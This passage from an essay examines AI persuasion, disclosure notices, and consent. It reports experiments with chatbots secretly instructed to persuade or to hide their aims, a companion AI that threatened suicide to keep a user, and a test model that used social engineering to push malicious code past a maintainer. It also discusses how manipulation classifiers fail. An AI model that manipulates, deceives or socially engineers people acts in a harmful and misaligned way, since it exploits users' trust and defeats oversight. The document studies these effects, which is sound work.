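The experiment is therefore a good test of ordinary chatbot use, but not of cases where people would learn something new from the label. Gallegos and colleagues' results help with those cases, because 89 percent of the people who saw the human label believed it, yet they were hardly more persuaded. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also cite an experiment by Boissin and colleagues in which conversations were about equally persuasive whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human. This is plausible because the merits of an argument, such as one for importing cheaper drugs, don't depend on who makes it.

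An AI label should matter more when the argument depends on who is speaking. AI accounts on Reddit posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, and readers would not have believed them if the posts had been labelled. None of these experiments tested this kind of persuasion, and Article 50 may be most useful against it.

### Telling people who paid

Buyers can usually guess that a chatbot is an AI, but not which products are sponsored. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* reports a test of labels that identify sponsored products. In early 2026, researchers had 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each choose one from a catalogue of about 5,500, expecting to receive it. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so without any influence, people would have picked a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

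| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first and described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

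(The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were sponsored. People who noticed no bias scored zero.)

People in the fourth group knew in advance that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw a label beside each one. They chose sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often than people who had no warning or labels, though this difference could be due to chance. Because each group had only about 400 people, the true reduction could be as large as 12 points. The comparison is also less certain because the two groups took part in separate studies a few weeks apart. With the persuasive chatbot, people chose sponsored books 41 points more often than they would have by choosing at random, so even a 12-point reduction would be less than a third of that gap.

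The labels roughly doubled the detection score, but 35.1 percent is still strangely low given that the labels showed which books were sponsored. The researchers suspect that people took the label as a fact about the book and didn't connect it with the way the chatbot was talking. Much of the persuasion also seems to have come from what the chatbots said about the unsponsored books, which had no labels. The chatbots raised doubts about these books or gave them perfunctory descriptions, and these tactics predicted people's choices better than praise for the sponsored books did. The researchers did not control which tactics the chatbots used, so this is only a correlation. If the same pattern holds for vacuum cleaners, a buyer would see "Sponsored" next to one model but be put off the cheaper rival by a remark that some owners find it noisy.

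Some of the models also explained the labels away by presenting sponsorship as a sign of a book's quality, which is the kind of ready-made interpretation that Aina's theory describes. They did this only occasionally and otherwise behaved much as they did without labels, so it probably isn't why the labels had so little effect.

After choosing a book, people could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no reliable differences between the groups. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and offered the same choice again. The share who kept the book barely changed among people who had used the search engine, but it fell by about 5 percentage points in all three groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. People who had seen the labels all along changed their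 minds as often as people who had not, so they apparently learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

The stakes were low, however. The average book cost $7.40 and about two-thirds of people preferred a dollar, so few can have cared much which book they got. The researchers also assigned sponsorship at random, so sponsored books were no worse on average than the others, and choosing one after seeing the label was not a mistake. People might pay more attention to a label on a £300 vacuum cleaner, and they would have more to lose by ignoring it.

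### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's third group saw the same badge as the second, with a much fuller card. The card warned that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion", named the position it would argue for and quoted its instructions. It also revealed that the chatbot had been told not to admit that it was trying to persuade them. Support for the policy rose by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups, and the researchers estimated that the card reduced persuasion on all 60 issues. People who had read it silently argued more with the chatbot and found it more manipulative, but they were not noticeably angrier and didn't leave the conversation sooner.

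Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain this with the persuasion knowledge model, which the marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994. According to the model, people learn over their lives what persuaders want and how they try to get it, for example that "offer ends tonight" is a sales tactic. This knowledge has little effect until people recognise a message as an attempt to persuade them, which changes how they interpret it. A buyer who hears from a salesman that a vacuum cleaner has an excellent filter wonders why he brought it up, but she takes the same remark from a friend simply as information about the filter.

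An identity disclosure gives people no reason to wonder about an AI's motives, since an AI may have no instructions to persuade anyone. An intent disclosure does give them a reason. The prosecutor example adds a separate, purely logical reason to prefer disclosing intent, because the judge needed to know the prosecutor's aim and reporting rule to interpret his reports.

The explanation fits less well with the fact that all the participants, including those who saw no label, had read that the chatbot was contacting them for "a campaign promoting this policy". This gave them a strong hint about its purpose, and the persuasion knowledge model predicts that a disclosure adds little when the purpose is plain. Perhaps people need to have the purpose spelled out. Or perhaps the most effective part of the card was disclosing that the chatbot had orders to hide its aim, which would make most people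 suspicious. An operator who had given no such order would have nothing as damaging to disclose.

A general warning may reduce AI persuasion even if it doesn't disclose a particular chatbot's instructions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking to a persuasive AI, some participants read a warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that they "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate". The warning did not reveal that this AI had such instructions. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy, and the views of people who had read the warning moved 1.8 points less than those of people who hadn't. In the second, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions, and the difference was 3.2 points,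 which was not quite statistically significant.

Combining the experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced persuasion by 48 percent, with a range of 37 to 60 percent. When they combined the results in points instead, the reduction was 2.1 points. People without a warning had moved by about 8.4 points on average, so this is a reduction of only about a quarter. The two calculations weight the experiments differently, and the 8.4 figure is very uncertain. A reduction of between a quarter and a half is probably a fairer summary than 48 percent.

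Some participants in the second experiment read the general warning and also learned which way the AI would argue. They moved 3.5 points less than people with no warning, while those who read only the general warning moved 3.2 points less. The experiment could have missed a difference of a few points between the two warnings, but it suggests that a good part of the benefit comes from simply raising the possibility of persuasion.

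The warning that the chatbot would promote some products protected the book buyers much less, perhaps because they had nothing to argue back with. Someone who expects a chatbot to push a housing policy has probably heard people argue about housing before, so she can think of considerations it has left out. A shopper who knows neither of two books has only the chatbot's descriptions to go on, and the researchers had asked participants not to look anything up.

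The persuasion knowledge model implies a more general limit on notices. A notice puts people on their guard, but they must then rely on what they already know about the subject and about how persuaders behave. If an AI system discovered a new way of persuading people, a warning would not give them the knowledge to resist it.

Warnings also seem to do little against flattery. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes a test of labels on a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to flatter users and agree with them. A basic AI label did not detectably change how people saw the chatbot. Labels that explicitly warned of sycophancy made people trust it slightly less and consider it less objective, but had only a limited effect on how susceptible they were to its advice. People may be less wary of someone who seems to be on their side than of someone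 who wants to change their mind.

### Pointing out tactics as they happen

Notices that commented on the conversation while it was going on reduced persuasion the most. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 Americans asked an AI adviser about a topic of their choice. The adviser had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful, such as high-risk decisions if they asked about managing money.

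About half the participants used an interface called DISARM, and the rest had the conversation without it. DISARM interrupted after the adviser's third reply to warn that the adviser could be manipulative. DISARM then put a small tag under each manipulative reply, classing the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on the reply highlighted the relevant phrase and showed the name of the tactic (flattery, for example), how it might be affecting the participant, and the hidden aim it might serve.

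People without DISARM moved 15.3 points towards the belief the adviser was promoting, and people with it moved 3.3 points. Those with DISARM showed little sign of being on high alert, since 40 percent of their messages offered no resistance. When they did resist, they challenged the adviser's claims about six times as often as its motives. DISARM also lowered their trust in the adviser's intentions more than their willingness to act on its advice.

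The design of the adviser probably made DISARM look more effective than it would be against a determined manipulator. The adviser could use at most one tactic per reply, had to drop any tactic after three uses, and had instructions to back off when someone resisted. If the tags encouraged people to push back, they also made the adviser ease off. DISARM revealed the adviser's hidden aims as well as naming its tactics, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of naming them.

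A tactic notice also works only if the chatbot uses a tactic that the notice can name. The chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment was told to rely on evidence and avoid emotional appeals, and it moved people who saw no intent disclosure by about 13 points. DISARM might have found little to tag in its messages.

| What the notice revealed | Study | Effect without it | Effect with it | Reduction |
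|---|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker is an AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 12.6 points | 13.1 points | None |
| Some products are sponsored | *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* | 41 points above chance | 36 points above chance | 14%, possibly chance |
| AI systems can be used to persuade | Orchinik and Rand | 8.4 points | About 4 to 6 points | 24 to 48% |
| The chatbot's aim and instructions | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 12.6 points | 6.3 points | 50% |
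| Tactics and hidden aims, during the conversation | Smith and colleagues | 15.3 points | 3.3 points | 78% |

These percentages are only roughly comparable, because the experiments used different topics, models and measures.

### Less persuaded, or better at judging?

One premise of the collapse argument is that no notice, however improved, would enable a person to judge a superhuman persuader. Better notices have clearly helped against current systems, including one that changed people's views about as much as the AI that beat champion debaters. But all these experiments measured how much people's views changed rather than how well they judged the persuader.

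Suppose the chatbot gives the buyer six good reasons and six bad ones. If a notice improved her judgement, she would reject the six bad reasons. If it only made her wary, she might give all twelve half as much weight. Researchers could find that the notice halved persuasion in either case, but in the second she would have discounted the good reasons as much as the bad ones.

To distinguish the two, researchers would have to vary whether the chatbot is right and check whether the notice reduces the effect of false claims more than that of true ones. None of these experiments did this, though Orchinik and Rand name it as a question for future research. Their participants' general trust in generative AI did not fall significantly, so people were not dismissing everything a chatbot might tell them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants also reported looking harder for flaws in the arguments.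 But the card reduced persuasion on all 60 issues, and the chatbot is unlikely to have had a weak case on every one. In the DISARM experiment, the adviser's aim was always harmful, so people were always right to be wary. Nobody knows how much the same tags would reduce the influence of an honest adviser who used a little flattery.

It is also unclear how these effects would change as AI systems become more persuasive. If an intent disclosure always halves persuasion, a system twice as persuasive as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's would move people who had read the card by 12.6 points, the same amount that the present system moves people who see no notice. If the card instead removes a fixed 6.3 points, the stronger system would move them by 18.9 points. The notice would reduce persuasion in both cases, but people who read it would still be persuaded at least as much as people without a notice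 are today.

### Who could write a truthful notice?

DISARM took its tags from the manipulative adviser's own plans. Smith and colleagues had instructed the adviser to plan each reply before writing it, including the tactic and the hidden aim. No outside monitor would have this advantage, because a real manipulator would have no reason to hand over its plans.

Smith and colleagues also tried to identify the tactics from the conversation alone. Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies, and an AI classifier labelled them too. They measured agreement with a statistic called kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

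kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means people agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. The two researchers' kappa scores ranged from .352 to .486, and the classifier's scores with them ranged from .010 to .106. If two people each flag half of 100 replies, they would agree on about 50 by chance. If they agree on 70, kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.4. At a kappa of 0.05, they would agree on only 52 or 53.

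A notice based on this classifier would be close to random. Someone will probably build a better one, and perhaps a second AI could do the classifying. The disagreement between the two researchers is harder to fix, because a classifier needs correct answers to learn from. If a chatbot mentions that most parents choose a certain vacuum cleaner, it may be applying social pressure or passing on a useful fact, and careful readers could disagree about which.

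Even the adviser's plan is an imperfect record, because it shows the tactic the adviser chose, which may not be what moved the person. None of the 12 people who tried an early version of DISARM rejected a tag outright, but people also accept false explanations of their own choices.

Operators can disclose a chatbot's purpose more easily than its tactics, because they know what they instructed it to do and can quote the instructions, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did. But the operators with the most to disclose have the most reason to be vague. For example, a shop could write that its assistant "helps you find products you'll love" without mentioning the commission. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures of purpose should be binding and auditable.

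An auditor could compare the notice with the chatbot's written instructions, but the instructions may not mention the chatbot's purpose. Hackenburg and colleagues made models more persuasive by using a second model to choose among their draft replies, which need not change the instructions. A company could also train its chatbot on records of which conversations ended in a sale, and then instruct it only to be helpful. A truthful notice would then have to describe the training, for example by saying "We trained this chatbot to increase sales."

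Sometimes the operator doesn't know how its chatbot influences users either. Smith and colleagues give the example of training that rewards a model for agreeing with users, which can reinforce their existing views and make them more dependent on its advice. An operator that had trained a chatbot to satisfy its users could truthfully disclose that goal, but not what the chatbot had learned to do to reach it. To measure the chatbot's effect, the operator would have to compare the choices of people who used it with those of similar people who did not, and even then it might not know how the chatbot produced that effect.

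### Notices that wear off or backfire

Every participant in these experiments saw the notice in a single session, but someone who uses chatbots every day could see it hundreds of times. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that this repetition may weaken its effect. The European Commission advises companies to design disclosures that avoid "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing a message that is always there. Smith and colleagues saw signs of this problem in early interviews, when people rarely used a panel that permanently displayed every tactic found so far. The final version of DISARM interrupts people once and then mostly lets them click to learn more.

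People probably stop paying attention to a notice sooner when it is rarely relevant. Orchinik and Rand's general warning is true of any chatbot, so a government could require it on all of them. It would then appear above recipes and homework help as well as sponsored recommendations, and people would correctly learn that it contains no information about their particular conversation. An intent disclosure that appears only when the operator has something to disclose should stay effective for longer, unless most chatbots come to be used for selling.

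A notice may also change the advice itself. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers who were paid more when the estimates were high inflated their advice further if they had to disclose this than if they could keep it secret. The estimators discounted the disclosed advice, but not by enough, and their estimates were worse than those of people who knew nothing about the payment. The advisers may have exaggerated more to make up for the discount they expected, or because they felt that giving a warning entitled them to exaggerate. Later research by Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that disclosure can also make people more likely to follow advice they distrust, apparently because refusing it would look like an accusation.

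A chatbot presumably feels no guilt that a disclosure could relieve, but training could still teach it to exaggerate. If a company trained its chatbot on conversations with people who had seen an intent disclosure, the training would favour the replies that best overcame the disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot could not adapt its replies in this way, because their server never received data on which card a person had seen. The models in the shopping experiment could respond to the labels, but nobody had trained them to do it well. The reductions of 50 and 78 percent therefore come from models that had not been trained to overcome the notice.

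### Making disclosure of purpose binding

Regulation 2024/900 already requires political advertisements in the EU to be recognisable as such and to name their sponsors, according to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr. If personal data determined who would see an advertisement, recipients must also be told the main criteria and the logic used to select them. A voter who sees an advertisement about pensions could then find out that a particular party paid for it, and that she received it because of her age and where she lives.

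Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the regulation's approach, though it does not govern chatbots, would suit them better than a label saying only that something is AI-generated. For the vacuum-cleaner chatbot, such a notice might read: "This is advertising. The manufacturer pays us, and we have instructed the chatbot to recommend its products. The chatbot uses your past purchases and what you tell it about your home." From the last sentence, buyers would learn that the chatbot has a personal model of them, but not what the model contains. The Commission's guidance that AI agents should reveal whom they act for is a small step toward this kind of notice. A court could still decide that Article 50 does not require that disclosure, because the article mentions only the fact that people are interacting with an AI.

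The rules would need adapting for chatbots. A political advertisement is the same each time a regulator looks at it, and its sponsor plainly wants votes, whereas a chatbot tells each user something different and may serve two or three sponsors in the same reply that helps the user. Lawmakers would have to decide when an operator's ordinary preference for its own products becomes a purpose it must disclose. Inspectors would need access to the chatbot's training records as well as its written instructions.

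Notices would also hurt honest persuaders. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants found the campaign's methods less acceptable after reading its chatbot's instructions, and were more in favour of penalising the campaign. A health service that openly used a chatbot to encourage vaccination might lose half its persuasive effect and some goodwill. To avoid these losses, operators will want to describe their purposes as blandly as the law allows, so regulators would probably have to prescribe the wording, as they do for the annual percentage rate on a loan.

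## Can consent be valid when a person cannot judge the influence?

Even if regulators prescribed honest wording, a buyer who read it might still be unable to tell which of the chatbot's reasons should persuade her. That would matter less if valid consent did not require such judgement, and in medicine it often seems not to. A patient who agrees to a heart operation can't tell whether the surgeon has picked the right valve and probably could not follow the full case for operating, but hardly anyone thinks her consent is invalid for that reason. Perhaps a buyer can likewise consent to persuasion she cannot assess.

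### Judging the surgeon instead of the surgery

The patient can assess whether the surgeon deserves her trust. In *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) describes how ideas about such trust changed. Patients once trusted a familiar doctor who had sworn to act in their interest. Critics compared this to small children's trust in their parents, because patients had no alternative and could not tell a good doctor from a bad one. Medicine then adopted consent procedures, detailed codes, record-keeping, monitoring and ways to complain or sue. These measures supposedly let a patient reasonably trust a surgeon she has never met, under rules she has never read, because other people enforce them. O'Neill is wary of this account and suspects that many patients mainly notice the loss of a doctor they knew.

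Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, argue that consent can never be fully specific or explicit, and that more specific consent is not always ethically better. They treat consent as a waiver. A surgeon has a standing duty not to cut people open, and the patient waives this duty for one purpose on one occasion, leaving the surgeon's other duties in place. To do this, she has to understand what she is permitting, but not surgery itself, and the surgeon has to speak to her honestly and in terms she can check.

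O'Neill's test for trusting someone is whether the evidence supports their "competence, honesty and reliability in the relevant matters", according to REF's *O'Neill 1*, a case study from Britain's national assessment of university research. By this test, the vacuum-cleaner buyer could validly agree to take the chatbot's advice if she had good evidence that its operator recommends vacuum cleaners competently and honestly. The first premise of the collapse argument would then be too strict, because she could judge the operator even if she couldn't judge the influence.

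### When the persuader can shape trust too

*A Point of View*, a BBC column on trust, notes that untrustworthy people have to pretend to be trustworthy, so they withhold evidence, tamper with it or bury it in glossy publicity. It adds that people are fairly good at placing trust in everyday matters, where they can find out enough to tell who deserves it. A superhuman persuader would presumably be better than any con artist at seeming honest, so people need evidence from sources it does not control.

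A chatbot's manner doesn't help a person judge its influence. Most participants in Sabour and colleagues' experiment called the manipulative advisers helpful. The chatbot's record is better evidence. Jones and colleagues found that people followed an inaccurate assistant much less once they saw how its advice turned out. But a record is informative only if the next case resembles the earlier ones. Suppose an assistant has given a buyer good advice on all of her last 50 purchases. The standard estimate of the chance that its next piece of advice will be good is (50 + 1) / (50 + 2), or 98 percent. But if the operator planned to be honest about purchases until she asked about her pension, the first 50 answers are almost no evidence about the quality of the pension advice.

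That leaves evidence from other people, which the surgeon's patient mostly relies on. Other surgeons can tell whether an operation was sensible, and courts can call them as witnesses. A system that persuades better than any human has no human peers who can evaluate its methods this way. Outsiders can still measure results without following the arguments, for instance by checking whether people who bought on its advice returned more vacuum cleaners than other buyers did. But the people who vouch for a product can become targets themselves. The UK AI Security Institute reports that in one of its tests in summer 2026, a model that was supposed to be solving a cybersecurity problem used social engineering to try to get an open-source project's maintainer to accept malicious code. The project's users relied on the maintainer to keep such code out.

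Persuasion also differs from surgery in that it works on the judgement a person would use to decide whether she had been treated badly. A knee operation leaves the patient's judgement alone, so if she can't walk afterwards, she knows it and can complain.

I think the surgeon comparison defends consent only in some cases. A buyer could validly agree to use a shopping assistant with a narrow job if outsiders measure its results and publish them where she can find them without asking the assistant. Her consent is much harder to defend if she agrees to take advice on any subject from a system and her only evidence of its good character comes from talking to it.

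### Refusing without judging

A person can also protect herself without assessing anyone, for example by deciding never to discuss her pension with a chatbot, just as most voters ignored the campaign texts in Tadepalli's example. O'Neill points out that a limited right to refuse does not require a capacity for independent, reflective choice, and that such rights are still very valuable because they protect patients from forced treatment.

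O'Neill also explains that this right is less useful than it looks, because it is hard to use when there are few alternatives and can shift formal responsibility to patients who feel powerless. Lawyers have an old maxim for this, *volenti non fit iniuria*, meaning that no wrong is done to someone who consents. A hospital can answer a complaint by pointing to the patient's signature, and a chatbot's operator could answer one by saying that the buyer was free to close the chat window.

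Refusing everything is also risky. In *Trust and the limits of consent*, a chapter of the same book, O'Neill recalls Cassandra, whose prophecies were true but whom nobody believed. Mistrusting reliable advice is also a mistake, and it becomes more harmful as AI advice improves. Someone who refuses to discuss a lump in her breast with any AI system is safe from manipulation but may find out too late that she needed a doctor.

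The psychologist Hugo Mercier is more hopeful, arguing in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than many suppose. They compare a message with what they already believe, look for good arguments, and consider whether the speaker is competent and has their interests at heart. When these checks give them no reason to accept a claim, they tend to reject it, which is why most propaganda and advertising achieves little. *Sophistry on Steroids?*, a draft paper by the philosopher Robin McKenna, draws on this work to suggest that there may be limits to how persuadable humans are, so AI might never persuade much better than people do.

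The results of Hackenburg and colleagues' contests have made that prediction out of date for typed conversations. They fit Mercier's broader view better, since about half of the people who opposed a proposal still did not support it after talking to an AI. But the contests also suggested that people who are hard to persuade may still be unable to tell true claims from false ones. Someone who resists both equally will often keep her old opinion, which protects her if that opinion was right.

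A system that can predict which claims will fail the checks Mercier describes can avoid making those claims, like the broker in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's example.

### Can people leave once they are attached?

Refusing to use an AI system is easiest before the first conversation. After months of use, refusing means giving up a habit, and the system may have affected how the person feels about giving it up. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on this. The researchers, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

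The researchers used a "steering vector", a pattern of numbers added to a model's internal calculations, to make five versions of the same model that differed in warmth. The warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned people to a version, and to conversations about either personal matters or British policy.

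| Rating, from 0 to 100 | Lead of warm versions over cold ones, in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | 7.4 |
| How likeable it was | 5.4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2, possibly chance |
| Feeling understood by it | 10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |

People enjoyed the warm versions less over time. In the first session, they found them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points, partly because they had come to like the cold ones more. They also felt less understood. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week in every version, and slightly faster in the warmer ones. After a month, the warm versions had no detectable benefit over the cold ones for people's emotional health or social lives.

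Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. They may have grown attached to the AI, or the approaching end may only have made them think about endings in general. When the time came, 44 percent chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people in a separate trial who had talked to it only once, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two trials.

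Kirk and colleagues also sorted people by whether their liking for the AI and their sadness at parting had gone up or down. Liking fell while sadness rose in 23 percent of cases, but about a quarter of people would have shown this pattern if both had changed at random. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. One more person showed the pattern for every 23 given a warm version of the AI instead of a cold one. This rose to one more in every 11 when the warm version also discussed personal matters and the cold one discussed policy.

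The study measured sadness and intentions, not failed attempts to quit, and the changes were small, so it does not show that people could not leave. But the changes do make continued use weaker evidence of consent. A user who renews a subscription in the fourth week may be doing it to avoid the sadness of stopping, even though she enjoys the conversations less than she did at first. An operator would be wrong to treat her renewal as proof that she valued the service.

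A free trial would not have warned her. Among people who talked to the AI only once, the warm version had no detectable effect on how much they wanted AI companionship a month later. They would have seen the AI at its most engaging in that conversation but learned little about the weeks after it.

Some companion products make leaving harder, either by design or as an unintended result of training. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Hiniker, 2026) used diaries and interviews to study 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. The companions coaxed them to keep talking and claimed to need their care, and one threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. The sample is too small to estimate how common this is. But a user who stays because she thinks her companion might kill itself is under pressure that most people would call manipulation from a human partner.

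"Attachment" may be too strong a word for what most users feel. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues. Psychologists normally require four things of an attachment: wanting to stay close, seeking comfort when distressed, using the relationship as a secure base for exploring the world, and distress at separation. Sadness when a conversation ends meets at most one of these criteria. The reviewers concluded that the studies did not establish attachment in this sense, or a distinct behavioural addiction.

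People can also be better off without a product and still go back to it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. The longer break slightly reduced loneliness and led people to spend more time with others, partly because they asked other people for help with tasks they would have given to AI. The reduction in loneliness persisted two weeks after they resumed using AI. Most participants used AI mainly for work and other practical tasks, so they hadn't intended it to replace anyone's company. A person can't give informed consent to a harmful effect like this if she notices it only when she stops using the product.

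### Can a good argument wrong anyone?

Consent may not be needed when a system persuades by giving good reasons. A mathematician who reads a valid proof can hardly help believing the theorem, but few people would say the proof violated her autonomy. On this view, appealing to someone's reason respects her, however powerful the argument is.

The reply depends on what counts as appealing to reason. McKenna quotes a definition by the philosophers Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas, which sets three conditions for rationally persuading someone to adopt an attitude. The persuader must bring the attitude about only by giving reasons, the other person must adopt it because she recognises some of those reasons, and the persuader must intend all of this. McKenna adapts the definition to AI by treating the company or campaign behind the system as the persuader, since many people doubt that an AI system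 has intentions.

The definition excludes a buyer who is swayed only by the number of reasons, but a buyer could meet every condition and still be steered. Suppose there are twelve good reasons to buy the sponsored vacuum cleaner and fifteen to buy a rival. A chatbot could steer her towards the sponsored one by giving her only the twelve, even though it uses nothing but reasons and she may recognise them all. The mathematician's position is different, because no further true facts could overturn a valid proof.

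Even a fair and complete argument might wrong someone. George Tsai argued in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014) that offering a person reasons can be disrespectful when it comes from distrust of her ability to weigh them herself and deprives her of the chance to do so. Suppose a woman who is deciding whether to leave her husband mentions it to an assistant. If the assistant immediately sets out a full and correct case for leaving, she may never work out what she thinks. Tsai's objection seems right here, but consent can answer it. If she had asked for the assistant's opinion, or asked it to wait until she had thought about the decision, the disrespect would mostly disappear.

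Individual consent does not easily resolve McKenna's main worry. Producing persuasive AI takes money and technical resources, and a few powerful groups could come to dominate what McKenna calls the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments a society uses to discuss its affairs. Even if every argument were sound and everyone who heard one had agreed to listen, some considerations would always be at hand while others had no one to argue for them. That would harm even people who never used the systems, and an individual can't waive the harm on everyone's behalf.

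### Standing by the choice afterwards

If consent beforehand is doubtful, approval afterwards might replace it. People would learn exactly how the chatbot influenced them and then say whether they stand by what they did. In the book-buying experiment, about six in seven of those who had kept their book after talking to a persuasive chatbot still kept it once the researchers revealed the sponsorship.

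Approval like this could mean that people chose well or that the influence was still affecting them. Researchers can test this by steering similar people in opposite directions. Suppose they randomly assign shoppers to a chatbot that promotes vacuum cleaner A or one that promotes B. In each group, 80 percent buy the promoted model, and 90 percent of those buyers still approve of their choice after full disclosure. So 72 percent of each group buy the promoted model and still approve. Because the groups are alike, at least 44 percent of all shoppers (72 + 72 − 100) would have approved of buying whichever model the chatbot promoted.

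Those buyers' approval doesn't show whether A or B suited them better, and an operator could not use it to show that they had wanted A all along. It also doesn't prove that anyone harmed them, since both machines may be good.

The problem is worse for larger choices because people become fond of the lives they end up with. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009) discussed a case of Derek Parfit's in which a fourteen-year-old girl decides to have a child. Years later she is glad she did, because she loves the child, but her gladness does not show that she was right to have a child so young. Someone whom a chatbot talked into moving abroad may likewise be glad she went because of the friends she made there.

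The obvious alternative is to require approval before exposure, as Cohen proposed for apps, but such approval leaves much unspecified, as Manson and O'Neill would expect. When a person agrees to "personalised encouragement" in January, neither she nor anyone else has pictured the sentence that will influence her in June.

Another test is what a person would have said, before she was exposed to the influence, if she had seen the whole process. John Christman (1991) proposed a version of this test in his account of autonomy. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she did not resist how it developed, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it, provided that nothing was impairing her ability to reflect at the time. Suppose a chatbot waits for evenings when a woman is lonely to sell her something. If she would have been horrified in January to learn that it would do this, she has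 a good complaint in June, even if she is happy with what she bought.

But an earlier self can judge results badly. People change their minds for good reasons that they could not have appreciated beforehand, and L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences, such as having a child, change what people value in ways they cannot foresee. Giving the January self a veto over every new opinion would rule out education. It seems better to ask her about the methods and the June self about the outcome. Approval of the vacuum cleaner in June would then not excuse exploiting lonely evenings. If nobody recorded what the January self thought, researchers could show the conversations to similar people who had not used the chatbot and ask whether they would agree to be treated that way.

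### How the law treats unequal power

Under the doctrine of undue influence, English courts have for centuries been able to cancel a gift or contract that one party obtained by abusing the other's trust. Such abuse is hard to prove, so courts sometimes presume it. The weaker party must first show that she trusted the other in relation to her affairs and that the transaction calls for an explanation. The stronger party must then show that the weaker party acted freely, often by proving that she had independent advice. In some relationships, such as doctor and patient or solicitor and client, courts assume the trust and influence without proof.

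The leading Victorian case, *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), also contains a test for approval after the fact. A woman who had joined a religious sisterhood gave almost all her property to its head, under rules that required obedience and forbade her to seek outside advice without permission. The Court of Appeal found no improper pressure but held that the presumption of undue influence applied. She still lost because she sued about six years after leaving, and most of the judges took the delay as acceptance of the gift. Her approval counted only once she had left the sisterhood and could take advice. By that standard, a buyer's approval would mean little while she was still talking to the chatbot every day.

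The presumption suits persuasive AI in one respect, because it requires the party that holds the records to explain the transaction. A user who had given her savings to the company behind her AI companion would have a reasonable case for extending the presumption to AI. It would not cover her purchase of a £300 vacuum cleaner, because such an ordinary purchase does not call for an explanation. An operator could make a great deal of money from sales that were each too ordinary to trigger the presumption.

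Other parts of contract law look for particular defects, such as false statements or threats. In *A Contract Law Perspective on Manipulative Persuasive Technology*, a doctoral thesis on English and Italian law, Faraoni (2024) argues that existing doctrines miss manipulation that works without deception. A system may find a motive that will make someone buy and keep appealing to it, but contract law treats the motive for agreeing as irrelevant. Even if the chatbot had learned that the buyer spends money when she feels like a bad mother, and kept mentioning her child's asthma, she would still have known the product, the price and the terms.

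Faraoni proposes that a person's motive for entering a contract should become relevant when an AI system has manipulated them into it. The contract would then be "para-void", a new category between a void contract, which never had any effect, and a voidable one, which stands until the wronged party cancels it. This would fill a gap, but a court would have to decide why a particular buyer agreed, which even the operator may not know. Reversing the burden of proof, as the doctrine of undue influence does, would probably help more buyers than a right that required them to prove the manipulation themselves.

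European privacy law addresses consent between unequal parties more directly. The preamble to the GDPR says that consent should not be a valid basis for using someone's data where there is a "clear imbalance" between that person and the organisation, particularly if the organisation is a public authority. European regulators also doubt consent given to employers, because workers may fear the consequences of saying no. In a 2023 case about Meta, Facebook's owner, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company's dominance does not by itself make consent invalid, but is an important factor in deciding whether people gave it freely.

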